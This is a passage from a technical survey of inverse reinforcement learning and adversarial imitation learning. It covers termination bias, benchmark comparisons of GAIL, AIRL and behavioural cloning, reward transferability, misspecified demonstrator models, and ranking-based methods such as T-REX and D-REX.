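GAIL's usual reward is never negative, so it encourages the agent to prolong an episode even when the demonstrator was trying to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a demonstrator who moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The learner instead goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 0 for going back and 1.10 for the final move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. Under these rewards, the direct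 route is better only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

An alternative reward, $\log D$, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode. AIRL's reward, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can have either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end episodes before it learns to imitate.

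The proof that GAIL matches the demonstrator's visits does not prevent this, because it assumes that behaviour continues indefinitely. Kostrikov and colleagues restored that assumption by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator sees this state in both the demonstrations and the learner's episodes, and learns a reward $r_a$ for it. Finishing is then worth an additional

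$$\gamma r_a+\gamma^2r_a+\dots=\frac{\gamma r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

after the last ordinary step. In the example, the discriminator now also takes into account that the demonstrator reaches the absorbing state sooner. With discounted visits, the direct route collects 70.0 and the detour 69.0. Kostrikov and colleagues found that adding the formula's value directly made training unstable, so they let the agent learn it step by step.

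The repair was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People supplied 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset. The learner failed completely with the positive reward and no absorbing state, but quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations once the repair was added.

Their method also needed about a tenth as many steps in the environment as earlier adversarial methods. It uses an off-policy algorithm, which learns from stored steps taken by earlier versions of the policy. GAIL's original algorithm is on-policy, so it collects new steps after each change to the policy.

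### Small tests for particular faults

Because a running robot can fail for many reasons at once, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a set of small tasks that each test one ability or expose one fault. They ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds and 500,000 training steps, mostly with default settings. An optimal demonstrator supplied as many steps as the learner trained for, so a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to explain the failures.

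In the risky-path task, a safe route reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut has an equal chance of reaching it in one step or leading to a state with a reward of −100. The 2008 maximum entropy method did badly because it treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose. Maximum causal entropy did well, as did the methods that evaluate individual steps instead of whole trajectories.

Two other tasks tested termination bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step has a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the demonstrator when the reward was +1 and did worse than random when it was −1. A third implementation did the reverse. GAIL's score on a task where episodes can end early can therefore depend heavily on the implementation.

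The shifted-start task uses a tree with two left-or-right choices. The demonstrator starts at the root and goes right twice, reaching a reward of 2. The learner starts after a wrong first turn, where left leads to +1 and right to −1. Every method that learned from demonstrations failed. Methods whose reward depended on the action did worse than random, because the demonstrator had always gone right, while state-only methods scored close to random.

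No method could have inferred the answer from these demonstrations alone, because they contain no information about either of the learner's two endings. A method succeeded by learning from comparisons between the learner's own trajectories. It did less well on a task that requires ten correct binary choices in a row, because it had to find the goal before it could learn that the goal was good.

On the other tasks, behavioural cloning tended either to match the demonstrator or to collapse.

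| Task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL and AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Find the centre of a grid despite 20 irrelevant random inputs | Near-optimal | One GAIL implementation did poorly |
| Say which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Matched the demonstrator | Mostly fell short |
| Walk to a nearby goal on a large grid | Matched the demonstrator | Mostly reasonable, but varied between runs |
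| Follow a randomly drawn parabola | Close to random | Most did well, but one implementation of each failed |
| Sort four numbers by swapping pairs | Close to random | Mostly reasonable, but below the demonstrator |

Freire and colleagues suggest that cloning generalises less well to new states because reward learning favours goal-directed behaviour. The parabola task fits this explanation, because cloning errors compound once the policy drifts off the curve. But the walking task also contains many unseen states, and cloning did best there. Freire and colleagues think that task's discrete states and actions made generalisation easier.

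The results also varied between implementations of AIRL. One nearly matched the demonstrator on the parabola task. Another did worse than random on that task but better than the first on the walking task. Because Freire and colleagues did not tune the settings, a low score may reflect an implementation's defaults rather than a weakness of the algorithm.

### Half a million trained agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices at once and trained over 500,000 agents. Their ten tasks combined eight environments with demonstrations from trained agents or people. Five environments involved running or walking, and in the other three a simulated hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every twentieth step.

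They drew settings at random and scored each agent by its average true reward over the whole of training, so fast learning counted. They compared options by the 95th percentile of each option's scores, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

The study confirmed termination bias on a larger scale. Without an absorbing state, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives in the five tasks where good behaviour prolongs the episode. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, which suggests that much of it came from the reward's sign.

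Rescaling the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often changed the score more than switching the reward function or the reinforcement learning algorithm did. It raised the score in some environments and lowered it in others. Starting from a cloned policy brought little benefit, because the untrained discriminator and value network made the policy worse before they had learned anything useful.

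Overfitting in the discriminator mattered mainly on the harder tasks. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on four of the running and walking tasks without explicit protection against overfitting. Where protection helped, a technique that limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard tools of supervised learning, did almost as well as methods designed for adversarial training.

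They also tested two parts of AIRL's discriminator. The shaping term made little difference to imitation. Including the policy's own action probabilities significantly reduced performance, mainly with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy. Fu and colleagues had added both parts to recover a transferable reward, but this study did not measure whether the reward transferred.

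### Human demonstrations

Several conclusions differed between human and synthetic demonstrations, although only the door and hammer environments had both. AIRL's reward worked best with synthetic demonstrations and an absorbing state, while GAIL's worked best with human demonstrations. With human demonstrations, the learner also did better with smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more protection against overfitting. It did better when the discriminator ignored the actions, too, although including them usually helped with synthetic demonstrations.

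Orsini and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is how the recordings end. People stopped when they thought they had finished, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it could not match the human recordings exactly. The two rewards treat the remaining differences differently. If the discriminator is 99.9% sure that a step came from the learner, AIRL's reward is −6.9 and GAIL's is 0.001. GAIL's measure of mismatch has a maximum value, while AIRL's has no upper limit and very heavily penalises states that the demonstrator never visited.

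Other explanations also fit the results. Some of the hammer recordings earned so little reward that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures. The environment reward also differed slightly from people's goals, since some people stopped before the door was fully open. The results show that a ranking based on synthetic demonstrations may not hold for human ones, but two environments are too few to show that GAIL's reward suits human data in general.

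### Rearranging the objects

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested policies in changed settings, which none of these comparisons of design choices did. It used a small robot that pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. The eight tasks include moving a block to the opposite corner, arranging blocks in a line and grouping them by colour. People demonstrated each task from a single starting arrangement, which the researchers chose so that an observer could work out the goal.

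The learner then faced up to seven variants of each task:

- Small shifts in the positions of the robot and objects, of up to 5% of the possible range.
- A completely new layout.
- New block colours.
- New block shapes.
- A different number of blocks.
- Slightly different friction and motor strength.
- All the changes that apply to the task at once.

Most variants change only one kind of thing, so a policy's failure on a variant shows which kind of change it cannot handle. All episodes of a task have the same length, so when an episode ends gives no clue about the goal.

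Toyer and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, GAIL and a variant of GAIL with a different measure of mismatch. They could not get apprenticeship learning to perform well on most of the tasks. The policies overfitted to the demonstrated arrangement and were especially brittle when objects moved far or changed colour. Training on several tasks at once, randomly altering the images and using a camera view centred on the robot sometimes helped with small changes, but none was enough when the new arrangement required substantially different behaviour.

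These tests measure policy transfer, so they don't show whether a reward learned from the same recordings could have trained a better policy in the new layout. A reward learner would face some of the same ambiguity. If a block always starts in one corner, "push it to the opposite corner" and "push it up and to the left for ten seconds" may fit the recordings equally well. A person prefers the first because of background knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

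### Scores from a tested library

*IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), a software library, is a useful reference point for the adversarial methods. It implements seven algorithms, and automated tests cover 98% of its code. Episodes in its benchmark tasks cannot end early, which removes termination bias from the comparison. The table gives average true rewards over five training runs.

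| Task | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −356 | 1,953 | 2,126 | −110 | 2,408 |
| Half-cheetah | −272 | 3,446 | 3,010 | 3,444 | 3,465 |
| Hopper | −60 | 2,243 | 2,671 | 2,675 | 2,631 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 283 | 294 | 276 | 298 |
| Walker | −22 | 2,512 | 2,643 | 722 | 2,673 |

GAIL came fairly close to the demonstrator on every task, and cloning was usually not far behind. AIRL did well on three tasks but closed only 9% of the gap between random behaviour and the demonstrator on the ant, and 28% on the walker. Gleave and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues used a custom ant and did not test AIRL on the walker. The new result doesn't contradict the original one, but it suggests that AIRL's success on the ant depends on details of the environment. AIRL's transfer theorem assumes that training has reached its optimum, so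 it offers no guarantee for rewards from runs where imitation failed.

### Does the training algorithm explain poor transfer?

Several researchers had replaced AIRL's original policy-training algorithm with SAC and found that the resulting rewards still transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that SAC was part of the problem. They propose a hybrid of two algorithms:

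1. In the original environment, run AIRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a mostly on-policy algorithm, to learn the reward.
2. In the changed environment, train a new policy on that reward with SAC, which makes better use of each step and explores more.

Tests of the hybrid used five pairs of environments, with five runs each. Three pairs were mazes with walls in different places. In the other two, the ant either lost the use of two legs or had legs twice as long. The tests compared all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and retraining the policy, which separates the quality of the reward from that of the retraining.

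Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly whichever algorithm did the retraining. The hybrid, which learned the reward with PPO and retrained with SAC, did best overall and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Using PPO for both steps also beat the remaining methods when a wall moved from one side of the maze to the other, but fell behind the hybrid on the harder pairs. A weak retraining algorithm can therefore make a reward look worse than it is.

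Zhang and colleagues also checked whether good transfer depended on when they stopped training. They took maze rewards from six points between 4 and 5 million training steps, and ant rewards from six points between 9 and 10 million. Transfer remained good at all of them, and also with either 10,000 or 1 million demonstration steps.

In the original environment, however, AIRL learned faster with SAC than with PPO on four running and swimming tasks, and came close to the demonstrator's performance. Someone choosing between SAC and PPO by imitation score would therefore have picked the version with the less transferable reward.

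### Testing the explanations

The experiments support the hybrid more strongly than the theory does. The first explanation blames SAC's entropy bonus. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward $r$ depends only on the state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the reward that AIRL recovers with SAC as

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]-f(s)+\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(a'\mid s')]$$

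where $f$ is a shaping function and $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. The last term depends on the policy $\pi$ and therefore on the original dynamics. But it appears only because the proof assumes that the learner receives an entropy bonus and the demonstrator does not. AIRL's own derivation gives both of them the bonus, and the term then cancels. With a finite set of actions, the term is also zero for a deterministic demonstrator, who takes each chosen action with probability 1.

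A follow-up by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the problem to off-policy training instead. It analyses an update that weights each stored step by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that took it. This ratio makes the updates noisy when the two policies differ. But standard SAC does not use such ratios, so the analysis doesn't directly describe it.

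Another possible cause is that AIRL's discriminator formula assumes the learner's steps come from the current policy, while an off-policy method supplies steps from older ones. This would fit Orsini and colleagues' finding that the policy term in the discriminator works badly with SAC. Testing an off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help separate these explanations. The first of the two 2024 papers tried one, TD3, but TD3's results in the original maze varied too much over ten runs to distinguish between them.

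Both papers also replace the linking condition in AIRL's theorem with a test on the matrix $P$ of next-state probabilities under the optimal policy. They claim that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if

$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|\mathcal S|-1$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The three-state world used earlier to explain AIRL is a counterexample. Its matrix $P-I$ has rank 2, as required, yet its demonstrations also fit rewards that differ from the true ones by more than a constant. The proof shows that only a constant shaping function leaves the reward unchanged when the discount factor approaches 1. It then concludes that the reward cannot change by more than a constant, but the ambiguity comes from the shaping functions that do change it.

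The follow-up paper also argues that the rank condition almost always holds in large worlds. It proves that, when transition probabilities are drawn at random, all but one of the singular values of $P-I$ approach 1 as the number of states grows. Singular values measure how close a matrix is to losing rank, and only the remaining one is zero. But in this random model every state can lead to every other in one step, which already satisfies AIRL's linking condition, whereas an agent in a maze can reach only neighbouring positions. The proof allows for a limited number of obstacles, but in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

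AIRL's theorem covers only the state-only reward term $g(s)$, but in both papers the listed algorithm transfers $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which still contains the shaping term and the old policy's action probabilities. A replication would need to compare these two rewards to find out whether the hybrid's success comes from $g(s)$.

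## Demonstrators who make mistakes, since 2018

In most tests so far, the demonstrators were trained agents that acted almost optimally for a known reward. People make mistakes, many of which follow a pattern. Whether an IRL algorithm treats a repeated mistake as a mistake or as a preference depends on its model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify three common models of the demonstrator. The first assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally, so the algorithm has to treat every slip as something the demonstrator wanted. The other two are the Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL and the maximum causal entropy model. Both allow for mistakes, but assume that serious mistakes, which lose a lot of reward, are rarer than minor ones. They can handle an occasional slip, but not a serious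 mistake that the demonstrator makes every day.

### A mistake that looks like a preference

Suppose a commuter can drive to work in 30 minutes by the main road or in 20 minutes through a new tunnel. She has nothing against tunnels, but doesn't know that this one has opened. She takes the main road on 49 of 50 trips, and on the other trip a diversion sends her through the tunnel. Her other journeys show that each minute of driving reduces her reward by 0.1 units, so the algorithm only has to infer how she feels about tunnels.

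If the algorithm assumes that her 49 trips by the main road were optimal, it infers that she dislikes the tunnel at least as much as 10 extra minutes of driving. The Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ gives an exact figure. Odds of 49 to 1 require the main road's reward to be higher by $\log 49=3.89$. Driving time alone makes it lower by 1, so the tunnel's penalty must be 4.89, equivalent to 49 minutes. The causal entropy model gives the same answer for a single choice like this one.

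More trips of the same kind would only make the algorithm more confident. Copying her route wastes 10 minutes per trip, but a navigation system that used the inferred reward in another city would accept a 48-minute detour to avoid a tunnel. If the data showed that she was unaware of the tunnel, the algorithm would infer nothing about tunnels from these trips, but the recordings don't show what she knew.

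### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

One response is to infer the demonstrator's errors along with the reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can't determine both. They model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases, and the observed policy is $\pi=p(R)$.

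Every reward is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments can resolve much of the usual ambiguity in IRL, but more environments don't resolve this one, because the planner could ignore the reward in all of them.

An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

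| Planner | Reward | The commuter, on this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and drives out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | Values taking the main road for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others | Hates the main road and always does what she hates |

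A program that describes any correct planner and reward can compute $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn $\pi$ into any explanation in the table, so each of these is almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues her goals with ordinary biases from someone who wants the opposite and plans to fail.

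Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable planner has to specify the strength of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since a contrived one could give the reasonable explanation the shortest program. The sign-reversal argument is stronger because it works even if the reasonable explanation is simple.

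Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation can't supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. In earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann review, Evans and colleagues modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Another project started with a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Either approach could still lead to wrong conclusions about the commuter unless the designer allowed for drivers who don't know about new roads. Other researchers add data, such as rankings of the demonstrations.

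### Which errors leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a fixed model of the demonstrator can be before it leads to a wrong reward, given unlimited data. They judge the learned reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
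|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking isn't guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

The Boltzmann model therefore works for a careless driver whose most frequent choice is still the best one, but it fails for the commuter because she most often chooses the slower road.

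None of the three models can guarantee either standard if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error in one of these would still give nearly correct policies, but they later proved that this isn't guaranteed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They used a distance between rewards that ignores scaling and shaping, and is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor or dynamics, the distance between the learned and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

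Potential shaping shows how this happens. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is $\gamma$ but the algorithm assumes $\hat\gamma$. The algorithm can't detect shaping that uses $\hat\gamma$, which can be rewritten as

$$\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\hat\gamma-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracket is harmless shaping under the true discount factor, but the last term is a real reward for reaching $s'$. If $\gamma=0.99$, $\hat\gamma=0.98$ and the hard shoulder of a motorway has a potential of −1,000, every arrival there adds 10 to the reward. If ordinary rewards are around 1, an agent that plans with the correct discount factor will park on the hard shoulder. An agent that plans with 0.98 in the original environment won't, so a test with the original settings wouldn't reveal the fault.

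Errors in the modelled dynamics cause a similar problem when the reward can depend on the next state. If the algorithm's model wrongly rules out skidding, the demonstrations do not constrain the reward it infers for a skid. If hard braking actually causes a skid 1% of the time, a spurious reward of 1,000 for skidding adds 10 to the average reward for braking hard.

These are worst cases, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards wouldn't produce such extreme values without evidence. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove some of these failures, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

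They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. If a driver chooses the left lane 50.1% of the time and the recordings show 49.9%, the algorithm infers the opposite preference. The mistake does little harm if she hardly cares about lanes, but it matters if she cares a lot and drives very carelessly.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Syed and Schapire's game could outperform a poor demonstrator if the designer knew which features were good. Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replaces that knowledge with a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward $r(s)$, and the model's probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

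$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i}r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}r(s)}}$$

Training has three steps:

1. Pick two demonstrations and cut a short clip from each.
2. Adjust the network to make it more likely that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration is better, and repeat with thousands of pairs.
3. Train a policy on the finished reward by reinforcement learning.

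The first two steps need neither the demonstrator's actions nor any interaction with the environment. Any strict ranking rules out a zero reward, which would score every demonstration equally. If a driver ranks laps of 60, 50 and 40 seconds from worst to best, the network may learn to reward speed and score a 30-second lap even higher.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they took 12 demonstrations from an agent at different stages of training and ranked them by their true scores. The table compares T-REX with GAIL and a form of behavioural cloning that doesn't need recorded actions. GAIL instead received ten demonstrations from the training stage that had produced the best of the 12.

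| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games, but a high score didn't always mean that the learned reward was accurate. On Q\*bert the learned reward correlated poorly with the true score, and the policy succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. On Pong the learned reward favoured long games over winning. In simulated running, T-REX also beat the demonstrations with the half-cheetah and the hopper, but with the ant it did worse than the best demonstration in one of the two tests.

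These results used perfect rankings, which contain information about the true reward. In a hopper test, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. Paid workers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations ranked 63–88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX trained on their rankings beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games. When trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, it beat the best human demonstration on three of five games.

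### Rankings made with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for human rankings. Their method, disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), clones the demonstrator and runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions. It ranks the noisier runs lower, then applies T-REX. They report that D-REX outperformed standard imitation methods on simulated robots and Atari games, and could significantly outperform the demonstrator.

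They also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and differs from the true reward by at most $e$ in any state, the learner is guaranteed to do better when

$$V^{*}-V_{D}>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the best possible value, $V_D$ is the demonstrations' average value, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the learned and optimal policies. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than 2 points, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The condition is partly circular, since $\epsilon_\Phi$ is small only if the learned policy already behaves much like the optimal one.

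D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding more noise makes the cloned policy worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that the second assumption may fail in complex tasks. It can also fail for the commuter, whose cloned policy always takes the main road, so only noise sends it through the tunnel. D-REX ranks those trips lower even if they are faster, and learns to penalise tunnels. T-REX could correct the mistake if she ranked her one trip through the tunnel first.

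### Several demonstrators, none of them optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces rankings with a declared limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. For demonstrator $k$, with policy $\pi_k$ and limit $\epsilon_k$, the reward must satisfy

$$V^{*}(R)-V^{\pi_k}(R)\le\epsilon_k$$

The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. With a limit of zero, the condition gives the ordinary feasible reward set.

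Suppose the designer declares that the commuter loses at most 10 minutes per trip. Her trips then show only that her dislike of tunnels is worth zero minutes or more. Suppose also that a second driver, with the same preferences and the same limit, always uses the tunnel. A dislike worth more than 20 minutes would put this driver over the limit, so the value must lie between 0 and 20 minutes. This range includes the true value of zero and excludes the Boltzmann estimate of 49 minutes. If the designer had declared a limit of 5 minutes for the commuter, the method would have excluded the true value.

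Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of rewards, and the true reward stays in it if the declared limits are correct. The paper's two main guarantees concern how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best policy under any remaining reward. One is that this shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and has small declared limits.

The other guarantee requires that, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator helps to rule it out, but no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. That demonstrator's deficit relative to the optimal policy must be close to its declared limit under a correct reward and above the limit under the wrong one. The limits therefore have to be tight as well as correct.

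Many rewards can remain, including a constant one. The algorithm chooses the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy that the designer believes is much worse.

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that acted as shortcuts. Demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know about. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

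| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version's result is more impressive because no demonstrator knew more than one shortcut. But the measure is lenient. A reward that is equal everywhere would score a perfect zero, since the optimal policy does as well as any other under it. The rule for choosing a reward guards against this, but value loss would have tested more directly whether the reward can train a good policy.

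The second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The researchers checked how often the learned model scored a correct answer above one with a small error. The feasible-set method did so in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward, because it favoured the demonstrators' most common errors.

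Both experiments used artificial demonstrators with simple gaps in their knowledge. The designer may not know how far real people's behaviour is from optimal, and finding out would normally require the reward that the method is trying to infer. The paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but this check requires some other way to judge good behaviour.

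## Methods without adversarial training, since 2020

In adversarial training, each update to the policy or the discriminator makes the other out of date, which can make learning unstable. Older maximum entropy methods avoid this, but they solve a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Since 2020, researchers have tried to remove one or both of these difficulties. Some of their methods keep parts of the earlier approaches. For example, f-IRL usually still trains a classifier, and methods that reset the learner to demonstrated states still train a policy and a reward against each other.

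### Matching the demonstrator's states

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) learns a reward $r_\theta(s)$ by comparing how the demonstrator and the learner divide their time between states. Let $\rho_E(s)$ be the share of time the demonstrator spends in state $s$, and $\rho_\theta(s)$ the share for an agent that maximises $r_\theta(s)$ plus an entropy bonus. The method adjusts the reward to minimise an f-divergence between $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\theta$. The f-divergences are a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. GAIL also reduces a divergence, but it changes the policy directly.

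For one form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\frac{1}{\alpha H}\operatorname{cov}_\tau\left(\sum_t\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)},\ \sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy, $H$ is the length of the task, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. Reducing $L$ raises the reward of states on trajectories that pass through places the demonstrator visits more often than the learner. In a one-step task, suppose the demonstrator ends in B 80% of the time and the learner 50%. The covariance for B's reward is then $0.8-0.5=0.3$, the same difference in visits that maximum entropy IRL uses. In longer tasks the two gradients differ.

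The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward and record its trajectories.
2. Fit a classifier $D(s)$ to tell the demonstrator's states from the learner's, and use $D/(1-D)$ as an estimate of $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$.
3. Adjust the reward network along the gradient.

The classifier only measures the ratio, and the reward is a separate network that remains useful after training. The derivation uses the trajectory probabilities of the 2008 maximum entropy model, so the gradient is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic.

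With one demonstration, f-IRL reached 82% of the demonstrator's score on the ant and at least 90% on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah. Maximum entropy IRL with a state-only neural reward reached only 54% on the ant but did about as well as f-IRL on the other three. With 16 demonstrations, f-IRL reached 84% on the ant and maximum entropy IRL reached 81%.

Ni and colleagues then trained new policies on the finished rewards in the original environments. On the ant, policies trained on f-IRL's reward again averaged 82% of the demonstrator's score, while those trained on the maximum entropy reward averaged 79%. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from the policy trained alongside the maximum entropy reward, not from the reward itself. Each average covers only three runs, and f-IRL later did poorly from new starting points.

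### One function for the policy and the reward

f-IRL still trains its policy and reward separately. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace both with a single function $Q(s,a)$, the value of an action. They start from the maximum causal entropy problem, which looks for a reward that gives the demonstrator the largest lead over the best competing policy, less a penalty on large rewards. Any $Q$ determines a state value, a policy and a reward:

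$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The last equation is the causal entropy recursion solved for the reward. The policy $\pi$ is already the best one for $R$, so there is no inner reinforcement learning problem to solve. Its expected reward plus entropy is simply its value at the start of the task. With a squared penalty of weight $\lambda$, and discounted averages scaled by $1-\gamma$, the objective becomes

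$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[R(s,a)-\lambda R(s,a)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrator's steps. If $Q$ can be any function on a finite set of states and actions, the objective has no inferior local maxima. That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. With continuous actions, the sum over actions is also impractical, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network with soft actor-critic (SAC) and alternate between updating it and updating $Q$.

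Along the demonstrator's trajectories, $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ averages to $(1-\gamma)V(s_0)$. Substituting this turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_E[\log\pi(a\mid s)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_E[R(s,a)^2]$$

The first term is behavioural cloning. The penalty accounts for the dynamics by linking the value of each state to that of the next. Garg and colleagues also offer an offline version that learns from the demonstrations alone.

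The same algebra explains why the reward transfers badly. Since $Q=\log\pi+V$, the reward that the algorithm returns for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R(s,a,s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')$$

The last two terms are potential shaping, so this reward has the same fault as the one state-action AIRL recovers. A new policy trained on it is rewarded for repeating the demonstrator's usual actions, even where those actions lead to different states.

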